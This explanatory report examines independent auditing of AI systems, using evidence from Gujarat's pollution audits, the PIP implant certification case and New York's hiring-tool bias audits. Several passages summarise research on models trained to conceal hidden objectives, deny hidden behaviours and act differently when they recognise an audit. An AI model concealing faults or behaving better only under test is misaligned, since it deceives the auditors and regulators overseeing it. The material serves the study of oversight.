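# Third-party auditing and independent verification of AI systems as a basis for regulation

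## What an independent audit is and when a pass should raise confidence

An audit is a systematic check of a system or organization against stated criteria, ending in a reported finding. Accountants audit company books, and other specialists do similar work on food suppliers and aircraft makers. AI audits range from a researcher sending a public chatbot thousands of questions and counting the wrong answers to a team spending months inside a company reading safety documents and interviewing staff. An audit is independent, or third-party, when the auditors are neither the system's maker nor its customer.

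In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, describes recent proposals from industry, state legislatures, Congress and the executive branch to have outside organizations assess AI systems.

Terminology varies between proposals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for checking whether a claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power behind a model, and "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a model or organization. An audit can include both. "Assurance" is the umbrella term for producing evidence, including tests and certificates, that justifies confidence in a system.

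*Auditing AI* (MIT Press, 2026), by eleven authors writing as the Marquand House Collective, defines an audit more loosely, as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" attached to an AI system (quoted in Diakopoulos, *Auditing AI Behavior*, 2026). This definition doesn't require the company's consent. Danaé Metaxa, one of the eleven, explains in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026) that most AI audits are done from the outside, whereas a firm under financial audit has to hand over its data. Metaxa's early example is SABRE, an American Airlines booking system from about 1960. Rival airlines noticed their flights missing from its search results and compiled the evidence. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned what it called "display bias". The rivals weren't neutral and saw only what travel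 agents saw, but their audit worked because the bias was visible on the screen and a regulator had the power to act.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses a stricter definition of an audit, which requires independence and predefined standards. Regulation mostly needs this stricter definition because an agency can hardly penalize a company for failing to meet unwritten expectations.

### One audit for the regulator and the buyer

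A regulator wants to know whether a developer meets the rules, and a hospital or bank wants to know whether to sign a contract with it. Both have trouble finding out because the relevant facts are inside the company, are often confidential, and take an expert to interpret. If one trusted outsider examined those facts, both could rely on the finding. Advocates say this would improve safety, make safety rules cost companies less, and reward companies for being careful.

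*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) makes the most ambitious case. It argues that a "single verification stack", meaning one shared set of technical tools, could demonstrate compliance with corporate standards, domestic law and international agreements, and that a company with credible evidence of quality might sell more. Brundage and colleagues, including Harack, argue that without audits, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less. They add that a shared assessment would spare each buyer a separate investigation and give a company a record of reasonable care if someone later sues. Nguyen, in *Assuring Intelligence*, argues that the first country with a trusted framework gains a competitive advantage. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by the advocacy group Fathom, argues that government cannot keep pace with the technology and that nobody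 should trust industry to evaluate itself.

Brundage and colleagues also give the main reason for doubt. They conclude that a single undifferentiated kind of audit cannot serve two different purposes equally well. Some audits help private parties reduce ordinary uncertainty, and a light check may be enough for that. Others have to support commitments where there is little trust. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed audit system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. The claim is therefore most likely to hold in a modest form, in which the regulator and the buyer share the evidence but may draw different conclusions from it.

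### What the auditor examines, and from where

An auditor can examine a model's behavior, a product in use, a company's controls, or compliance with a particular law. A pass on one is weak evidence about the others.

A model that refuses harmful requests in a test chat may still do damage once a developer connects it to tools and lets it act over many steps. A model with alarming abilities, on the other hand, can be low-risk inside a product with strong filters and monitoring. A looser filter or a new tool can also change the risk while the model stays the same, so a test result from the spring may not apply to the product customers are using by the summer.

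An average score can also hide poor results for some users. Penn Engineering reports that Metaxa's group tested chatbots on US abortion law and found about 78% of answers accurate across the fifty states. Accuracy was 44% for North Dakota and 99% for Vermont, and it was lowest where the law was most restrictive. An auditor who required 75% accuracy on average would have passed these chatbots, even though they were least accurate for the users whom a wrong answer could hurt most.

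Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for conclusions about a whole company that rest on a correct finding about one part of it. A developer runs many models at once, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product, and an audit of the flagship model does not cover them. A company may also protect its public interface well but its model weights (the numbers that training produces) poorly, and a thief who copies the weights gets the model without its safeguards. Compliance audits are narrower still, because the law determines which questions the auditor has to ask. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that few existing resources address both how an organization builds and deploys a system and what the system then does.

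Checks differ in who does them. In a first-party check, the maker tests its own system. In a second-party check, the customer tests it or hires someone to. The maker knows the system best but has the strongest reason to be lenient, while a third party has less reason to be lenient but usually has much less access. Companies usually choose their own assessors, though government institutes in Britain and the United States have also tested models before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore overstates a little when it says that AI safety claims still rest "entirely" on tests that companies produce or on assessors they select.

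*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of auditor access. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the whole model, including its weights and the values it computes internally as it runs, and can train it further to see whether dormant abilities emerge. "Outside-the-box" access adds documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

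Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors need at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit. Casper and colleagues agree that querying is useful but point out that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, so an auditor mainly finds what the chosen queries happen to reveal. An experiment by Marks and colleagues, summarized in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), partly supports Casper and colleagues. One group trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it, and other teams tried to find the objective without being told what it was. Several teams found it with the help of the training data, but the team without that data failed.

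### Five conditions

Five conditions largely decide how much a pass is worth.

- Independence: the auditor should lose nothing by reporting bad news. NTIA's *Independent evaluations* (2024), from a US Commerce Department agency, treats this as the foundation of auditing in other fields. Who chooses and pays the auditor matters a great deal here, as a randomized trial among pollution auditors in India found.
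- Competence. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) values the British assurance market at over £1 billion and concedes that the quality of what it sells is unclear. Certificates of competence exist, but none comes from a body with accreditation, which is official recognition that a certifier is itself able and impartial.
- Access deep enough for the question. A claim about biased search results may need only a screen. A claim that a company has disclosed all its serious incidents needs its records.
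- A clear standard. Open-ended exploration suits harms that nobody has yet defined, but the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) found that assessment against a defined standard can be highly compelling in prompting specific action. Where no agreed standard exists, NTIA wants auditors to disclose their methods so that others can check them.
- A consequence for failing. An audit produces information, and as Diakopoulos stresses, somebody else has to understand it and act on it. If a company can fail, say nothing and carry on selling, the audit protects nobody.

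### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the amount by which a pass should raise confidence in a system. Suppose that one AI system in ten has a serious fault and that 95% of sound systems pass the audit. The calculation also requires the miss rate, the chance that a faulty system passes.

Picture 1,000 systems, 100 faulty and 900 sound. Of the sound ones, 855 pass. If the auditor misses 30% of faults, 30 faulty systems pass as well. A buyer who sees a pass is therefore looking at one of 885 systems, of which 30 are faulty:

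P(fault given a pass) = 30 ÷ (30 + 855) ≈ 3.4%

The pass has cut the chance of a fault from 10% to about a third of that. If the auditor misses 90% of faults, then 90 of the 945 systems that pass are faulty, or about 9.5%. That pass barely lowers the risk, even though the certificate might look identical.

| Miss rate | Systems that pass, of 1,000 | Chance of a fault after a pass | Chance of a fault after a fail |
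|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 860 | 0.6% | 68% |
| 30% | 885 | 3.4% | 61% |
| 60% | 915 | 6.6% | 47% |
| 90% | 945 | 9.5% | 18% |
| 95% | 950 | 10.0% | 10% |

In the bottom row, faulty and sound systems pass equally often, so a pass gives no evidence about whether a system is faulty. How much a pass should raise confidence depends on the ratio between those two pass rates. The overall pass rates in the second column are a poor guide to choosing an auditor. A decent auditor passes 88.5% of systems and a nearly useless one passes 94.5%, but an outsider who doesn't know how many systems are faulty could easily attribute the gap to a difference in clients. The starting risk also matters. If half of all systems were faulty, a system passed by the auditor with the 30% miss rate would still have a 24% chance of being faulty.

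By the same arithmetic, an audit that is good enough for a buyer may not be good enough for a regulator. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) gives a rule for acting on a pass: accept when the chance that the object is sound is at least L ÷ (V + L), where V is the value of accepting a sound object and L is the loss from accepting a bad one. If a buyer's loss from a faulty system would be ten times the value of a sound one, the buyer needs 90.9% confidence. Confidence before the audit is 90%, which is slightly too low, but a pass from the auditor with the 30% miss rate raises it to 96.6%, so the buyer accepts. A regulator might put the loss at a hundred times the value, because the harm would fall on the public. The regulator then needs 99% confidence, which a pass provides only if the auditor misses fewer than about 8.5% of faults. The buyer and the regulator can share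 the evidence, but both need to know the miss rate to tell whether a pass is enough for them.

### Where a miss rate comes from

How much a pass should raise confidence depends partly on the number of prompts tested and how rare the harm is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public benchmark, in which the model produces nothing harmful. If the model's true rate of harm were one response in a hundred, this clean result would occur only 0.5% of the time, so it is good evidence that the rate is lower. If the true rate were one in a thousand, the clean result would occur 59% of the time (0.999 multiplied by itself 520 times), and getting that below 5% would take nearly 3,000 prompts. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 responses, even a test of 100,000 prompts would come back clean 37% of the time.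 These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but test writers often produce families of prompts from a template, which makes a clean result weaker evidence.

A pass also means less when the audit budget stays fixed while the thing being audited grows. Bańka and Chudziak studied documents rather than AI systems, but their model carries over. A checker examines five claims in a document that contains two false ones. The document passes 22% of the time if it has ten claims and 88% of the time if it has eighty. Something similar probably happens when a client goes from two models to twenty and its auditor still has the same staff and the same six weeks.

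Planting faults in models is a more direct way to measure how often audits miss them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and to deny it under questioning. An AI investigator then examined each model and submitted ten guesses. It found the behavior in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58% with the best tool, which used a second model to generate varied prompts. These success rates are generous, because only one of the ten guesses had to be correct. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger one would presumably do better.

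The best tool in *AuditBench* found about 87% of behaviors in one class of models, but most of its advantage disappeared in another, where the training had hidden the behavior more thoroughly. An auditor's miss rate therefore depends on the fault. Deeper access did not reliably help. White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones, and one white-box tool, which pushed the model's internal states toward honesty, cut success to 22.3%. Taken with the experiment in which training data proved decisive, this suggests that access helps when the auditor knows how to use it, and that competence and access are hard to score separately. Every model in *AuditBench* had a fault, so the results give no rate of false alarms.

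An audit is much less reliable if the system can recognize the test. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) calculates how often a hypothetical system that fails in 6% of cases, more than its standard allows, would wrongly be certified after an audit of 400 trials. The rate is 0.2% if the system cannot distinguish the audit from normal use, 8.7% if it recognizes half the trials, and 74.3% if it recognizes all of them. These figures rest on a guess that recognition cuts the failure rate by 60%, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute. A developer can produce the same effect on purpose. Casper and colleagues note that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model's outputs on them without fixing the flaw.

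An auditor may also find a fault and not report it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models the chance that an audit exposes a fault as the chance of catching it, multiplied by the chance of reporting it and by a factor for the quality of the evidence. For the least independent auditors to whom it gives any credit, the paper sets the chance of reporting at 0.6, which is also an assumption. In the example above, an auditor who catches 70% of faults would then expose only 42%, and the risk after a pass would rise from 3.4% to 6.4%, just as it would if the auditor were less skilled and caught only 42%.

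Buyers and regulators rarely see any of these numbers. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the access they had. Kaur argues that readers cannot judge a clean result without a positive control, a trial of the same procedure on a model known to have the fault. She writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Publishing the rate once would therefore not be enough, and an auditor would have to repeat the trial, with freshly planted faults, for each new generation of models.

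## Auditors paid by those they audit: Gujarat's factories and the PIP breast implants

In most audit markets, the audited organization chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same auditor again. An auditor who reports bad news may lose a client, and one known for leniency may gain a few. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this distorts findings, because an honest pass and a dishonest one look identical. The best evidence comes from a two-year randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial, which measured factories' pollution separately from what auditors reported.

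### How Gujarat audited its factories

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant in the category the trial studied hired a private audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollutants, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules looked strict on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the Board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

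Hardly anyone trusted the results. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the sample, cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the readings they reported. The Board barely reviewed the reports because it considered them useless for enforcement. Industry sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the Board never followed up on them, but lost.

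The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For 240 control plants nothing changed. For the other 233, the researchers and the Board changed the auditor's position in four ways:

- A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
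- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Toward the end, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of control plants, without warning the auditors there. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

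### What the auditors reported

The legal limit for particulates (fine dust and droplets) from a boiler stack was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. At control plants, auditors reported 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of that limit, and only 7% above it. In the re-checks, 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were above the limit. A reading just under the limit lets a dishonest auditor report compliance without the figure looking suspiciously low.

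Other pollutants showed the same pattern, and the new arrangement removed most of it. The first two rows below combine estimates from Duflo and colleagues. The last two follow by arithmetic, assuming all the errors favored the plant.

| Readings for all pollutants | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to re-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
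| Miss rate (violations reported as compliance) | 65% | 14% |
| Chance of a violation after a pass | 34% | 8% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 28.8% of readings to 5.4%. Under the usual arrangement, a passing report lowered the estimated chance of a violation only from 44% to 34%, so the regulator was right to think the reports nearly useless.

False reporting probably explains most of the gap between the auditors' readings and the re-checkers'. Some of the gap may be innocent, because auditors booked their visits in advance and a plant could switch on its filters for the day. But plants in the treatment group had the same advance notice, and most of the gap disappeared there.

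The same audit firms reported more honestly when the plant had no say over their pay, so the new arrangement did not work simply by attracting more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both the treatment and control groups. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at treatment plants than at control plants, although the treatment plants were, if anything, slightly cleaner.

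### What the plants did about it

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed emissions in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at treatment plants than at control plants. Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty control plants account for part of the estimate, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. They give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

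The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Many plants were so far over the limit that they could make a large cut and still exceed it. At plants that discharged without further treatment, for example, re-checks of biochemical oxygen demand, a standard measure of water pollution, averaged 191 milligrams per liter against a limit of 30.

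The cuts in pollution came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, because they were the most likely to be penalized if an audit report was accurate. When the Board's own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, it issued a closure warning or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so more than 70% of the time. Better audits also did not stop plants from avoiding them, as around three in ten plants in both groups filed no report in a given year.

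### Which change mattered

The researchers introduced the changes as one package, and the sample was too small to test each change separately, so the randomization supports only a claim about the package as a whole.

There are hints that both accuracy pay and re-checks made auditors more accurate. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at treatment plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to control plants, but nobody randomized the timing. Auditors who had recently had a re-check at one control plant also became more accurate at other control plants, presumably because they expected more re-checks there. The comparison within firms rules out the explanation that higher pay simply gave auditors more money to do the job properly, because a firm working in both groups had that money in both.

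The rest is economic reasoning, though I find it hard to fault. If auditors get a higher fee but nobody checks their work, they can keep the money or pass some of it back to the plant. If someone checks the work but the plant still picks the auditor, auditors can still win business by being known as lenient. Assigning auditors at random achieves little if the fee doesn't cover laboratory work.

 A government that adopted only the central pool could not cite the trial as proof that it would work.

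Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the package at about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, the benefit at $7,300. They warn that over a longer period the re-checkers might start colluding with the auditors. The money for the pool came from research funds, so a permanent scheme would need a levy or a public budget.

### PIP and the certified factory

Gujarat's auditors at least had the right task, which was to measure pollution where it left the plant. In the PIP scandal, the certifier's task did not include checking which silicone was in the implants, the most important fact about the product.

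Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French maker of silicone breast implants. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that PIP's managers began filling some implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the required medical gel around 2000. They did this at random, so a woman could find out which gel she had only by having the implant removed. French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then some 300,000 women had received the implants, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017).

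To sell implants in the EU, PIP needed the CE marking, which declares that a product meets EU requirements. For riskier products, the manufacturer must first hire a notified body, a certifier designated by an EU state. (The EU's AI Act also uses notified bodies for some high-risk systems.) PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland. Under the Medical Devices Directive of 1993, TÜV had to assess PIP's quality system, examine the implant's design dossier, and check periodically that PIP was following the approved system. The directive allowed unannounced visits and product tests but did not generally require them.

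Verbruggen and van Leeuwen count eight visits by TÜV Rheinland to PIP between 1998 and 2008. TÜV announced all of them in advance, never physically inspected an implant, and let PIP keep its certification each time. The company maintains in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test the final products. That is a fair description of the directive, but few patients would have understood the CE marking to mean only that.

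### Whether the certifier was liable

PIP went bankrupt in 2010, so many of the women sued TÜV. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sought €40,000 in the German courts, arguing that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Germany's highest civil court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through business records. If they have evidence that a device may not comply, however, they must take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. The EU court also held that notified bodies are meant to protect the end users of devices, but left national law to determine when these bodies must pay damages.

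Schmitt lost in Germany four months later. The German court found no basis for concluding that TÜV knew or should have known of the fraud before she received her implants. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen point out a problem with this test, because a certifier that makes only announced visits is very unlikely to find the evidence that would oblige it to look harder. In their view, certification of this kind depends largely on companies' willingness to follow the rules and is not meant to detect fraud.

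A French court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned that reversal in 2018. If the reversal had stood, some 1,700 women would have had to pay back their compensation, Medical Xpress (2018) reported. In a separate action in 2021, the Aix court found TÜV liable and awarded €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). The awards totalled about €40 million. The Paris appeal court also ruled against TÜV that year.

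The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), which reviewed the Paris decision, gives the fullest account of what TÜV's auditors missed. The auditors checked raw materials by looking at purchase orders. From 2002 those orders showed too little approved gel for the number of implants PIP was making, and in 2004 PIP bought none. The auditors also recorded serious and recurring problems with sterilization and complaint handling, but played them down and recommended keeping the certificate. The Paris court was confident that an unannounced visit from September 2006 onward would have exposed the fraud, because PIP took no particular care to hide its orders of industrial gel except during audits.

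TÜV's lawyers replied that comparing gel purchases with implant numbers was not simple. PIP bought seven other silicone gels from the same supplier, and an auditor would have had to separate the orders, work out how much gel each type of implant needed, and allow for stocks and cancellations. They added that reported rupture rates for PIP's implants were in line with those of other makers until late 2009. These points are reasonable for a modest shortfall but much weaker for a year in which the company bought no approved gel.

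The judges also criticized TÜV's French subsidiary, which supplied the auditors. The subsidiary had done business with PIP since 1997 and had grown steadily closer to it, to the point of managing the commercial relationship and setting the certifier's fee.

The Cour de cassation upheld TÜV's liability but sent one point to an appeal court in Lyon. The Paris judges had counted TÜV's liability to a distributor only from September 2006, although the missing gel had already justified a surprise visit before then. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the courts had definitively confirmed TÜV's liability, while TÜV Rheinland stressed that the court had quashed, in whole or in part, rulings from three appeal courts and that criminal courts had recognized the company as a victim of PIP's fraud. Both accounts are accurate, since a certifier can be both deceived and negligent. *Product Liability and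 Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) summarizes two further rulings from 2024 that again treated a certifier as liable where it should have made inspections that could have revealed the defect.

The French and German courts reached different outcomes partly because they relied on different facts. In Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's account of the German case, TÜV had never audited PIP's business records, and PIP had falsified invoices to make its gel purchases look normal. The French judges found that auditors had seen genuine orders that were plainly too small.

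The French ruling is directly relevant to the idea of a single audit for regulators and buyers. The court allowed claims from women and distributors outside the EU because the CE marking inspired trust there too, although it had no legal force. Distributors' contracts listed the marking as a feature of the product. PIP needed the certificate for European regulators, but it also became a selling point worldwide and spread misplaced confidence in the implants.

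### How EU device law changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) replaced the directive and turned most of what Schmitt had asked for into explicit duties. As Verbruggen and van Leeuwen explain, notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and check samples of the product against the approved design. They must also verify that the quantity of raw material matches the number of finished products, a comparison that would have exposed PIP. The regulation also tightened the rules on certifiers' independence and competence but left their liability to national law.

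It also kept the manufacturer as the client. The European Union's (2026) rules on assessment deadlines still refer to a contract between the manufacturer and the notified body. The European Commission (2025) has proposed reducing the burden of the device rules, and its proposal would amend the annex that contains the inspection duties.

### Incentives, scope and the problem of measurement

An auditor's honesty depends heavily on the contract. Gujarat already had qualified auditors, legal limits and severe penalties on paper, yet auditors missed about two-thirds of violations until someone other than the factories chose them, paid them and checked their work. Licensed AI verifiers could face the same pressure wherever they compete for developers' business.

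The Gujarat arrangement would need some adjustment for AI, because there are few frontier developers and an auditor may need months to understand one of them. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is costly. They also note that auditors in a concentrated market have more reputation to lose, but that recent American experience suggests this is not enough without oversight. Liability gives auditors another reason to be careful, but it can take years to establish. French courts were still settling its extent thirteen years after the PIP fraud came to light.

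The PIP case is weaker evidence that auditors are compromised by being paid by the companies they audit than it first appears, because the fraud also deceived the French health authorities, which had no fee at stake. Even an auditor with perfect incentives might well have missed it if they made only announced visits and read only the documents PIP supplied. Someone has to check whether the paperwork matches the product. An auditor of AI systems could do this by confirming that the model under test is the one customers receive, or by comparing the computing power a developer has bought with the training runs it has disclosed.

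The comparison with AI is limited because many AI risks can't be measured in an agreed way. Two competent technicians who sample the same outlet with the same method should get similar readings, so a large and systematic gap points to a false report. A few claims about AI systems can be checked this way, such as the accuracy of answers to a fixed set of questions, but many of the most serious risks cannot. There is no agreed unit for a model's tendency to deceive its users or for the help it would give to someone building a weapon, so two honest auditors with different methods could reach opposite conclusions. A re-check could not then tell dishonesty from honest disagreement, and paying auditors for accuracy would reward them for copying the re-checker's method. Random assignment and central payment would still work, because neither depends on measurement.

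Planted faults offer a partial substitute. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman that whoever hires a monitor should secretly change something at random and see whether the monitor reports it. They regard their own re-checks as a stand-in for this. A regulator could test AI auditors the same way, by mixing models with known hidden behaviors among ordinary ones and tying the auditors' pay or license to the results. This would test their skill and honesty only on faults that someone already knows how to plant.

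## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City avoided part of the measurement problem by requiring auditors to calculate one simple number. Under its Local Law 144, employers who use software to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and must publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms. The City Council passed it in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on July 5, 2023, after two delays.

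### What employers have to do

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank or classify candidates. It applies only to jobs associated with an office in the city. The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that a résumé-screening tool can be covered even if a person makes the final choice, because the law treats screening as an employment decision. A program that searches a database for people to invite to apply is not covered, because those people haven't applied yet.

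The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules it does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors.

Before using a covered tool, an employer needs an audit less than a year old. It must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days in advance. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), describes a right to opt out, but Wright and colleagues point out that employers need not offer a human alternative unless another law requires one.

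Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether violations are counted by tool, applicant or job posting. An employer that commits one violation a day can owe at most $547,500 for a year.

The city has no list of approved auditors. Auditors may not work for the employer or the software vendor, have helped to build or use the tool, or hold a financial interest in either company. Employers can still choose and pay the auditor, and hire a different one the next year, much as factories could under Gujarat's usual arrangement.

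### The impact ratio

The number at the center of the audit is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines it as the rate at which a tool selects members of one group, divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is:

(40 ÷ 100) ÷ (60 ÷ 100) = 0.40 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.67

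The auditor does this for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

US employment practice has long compared such ratios with four-fifths, or 0.8. A lower ratio suggests disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it, and calls for further investigation. The tool in the example would have to select at least 48 women to reach 0.8. Wright and colleagues stress that four-fifths is a rule of thumb, and that a ratio above or below it does not establish whether an employer has discriminated. The rule's federal future is also uncertain. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports a federal memo from June 2026 arguing that disparate-impact enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination.

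Local Law 144 sets no failing score. An employer whose tool scores 0.67 can post the figure and keep using the tool. According to the city's guidance, the law requires no particular action after a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply. Any consequence therefore has to come from another agency or a lawsuit.

### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio does not measure a tool's validity, meaning whether it picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would score close to 1 for every large group but be useless to the employer.

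The required calculation also leaves out age and disability, so software that automatically rejects older applicants could still get a perfect ratio in a New York audit. Wright and colleagues note that the first algorithmic hiring case settled with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, concerned software of this kind.

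Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the reports that Wright and colleagues examined, this removed a fifth of the ratios, mostly for indigenous groups. The exclusion has a good reason, since ratios based on a few people vary widely by chance. A tool that selects 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women has a ratio of 0.67, but if it had a 50% chance of selecting each applicant, a gap at least that large would arise about half the time. With 100 men and 100 women, the equivalent gap would arise less than 1% of the time. The city sets no threshold for statistical significance, so readers have to look at the number of applicants as well as the ratio.

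Combining data can hide bias too. Employers that use the same tool may pool their records, even if they hire for different kinds of job. Suppose the tool selects 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women at one employer, and 40 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women at another. The pooled ratio is 1, and both employers can post it, although each has a ratio of 0.67 against one sex. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports a Stanford study that found a similar weakness, in which tools passed bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

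When a tool produces a score rather than a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. The critique *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1. But if the ten highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only the top ten, no woman gets an interview.

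### Few audits and no way to count violations

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer.

| Employers | Checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in the city | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
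| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The 95% of employers for which the students found no audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover the one it uses. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have posted its report somewhere the students didn't find. It may also have never heard of the law, or have a report that it prefers not to publish. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The sample also leaned toward employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the city as a whole.

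Whether an employer gets an audit probably depends heavily on its own judgment about whether the law covers it. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. If two companies use identical software and one gives the score slightly less weight than an interview, only the other needs an audit. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, considers this a proper reading of the law, since it does not cover employers as long as human managers play the predominant role. That may be right, but an applicant cannot see how much weight a manager gave to a score, and the manager may not know either. The law also provides no formal way to challenge the employer's decision. Any audit duty, including Illinois's compulsory annual audits of frontier developers, is weak if only the company can tell whether the duty applies.

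The published results also look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports fell below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry estimated that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of 0.8. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

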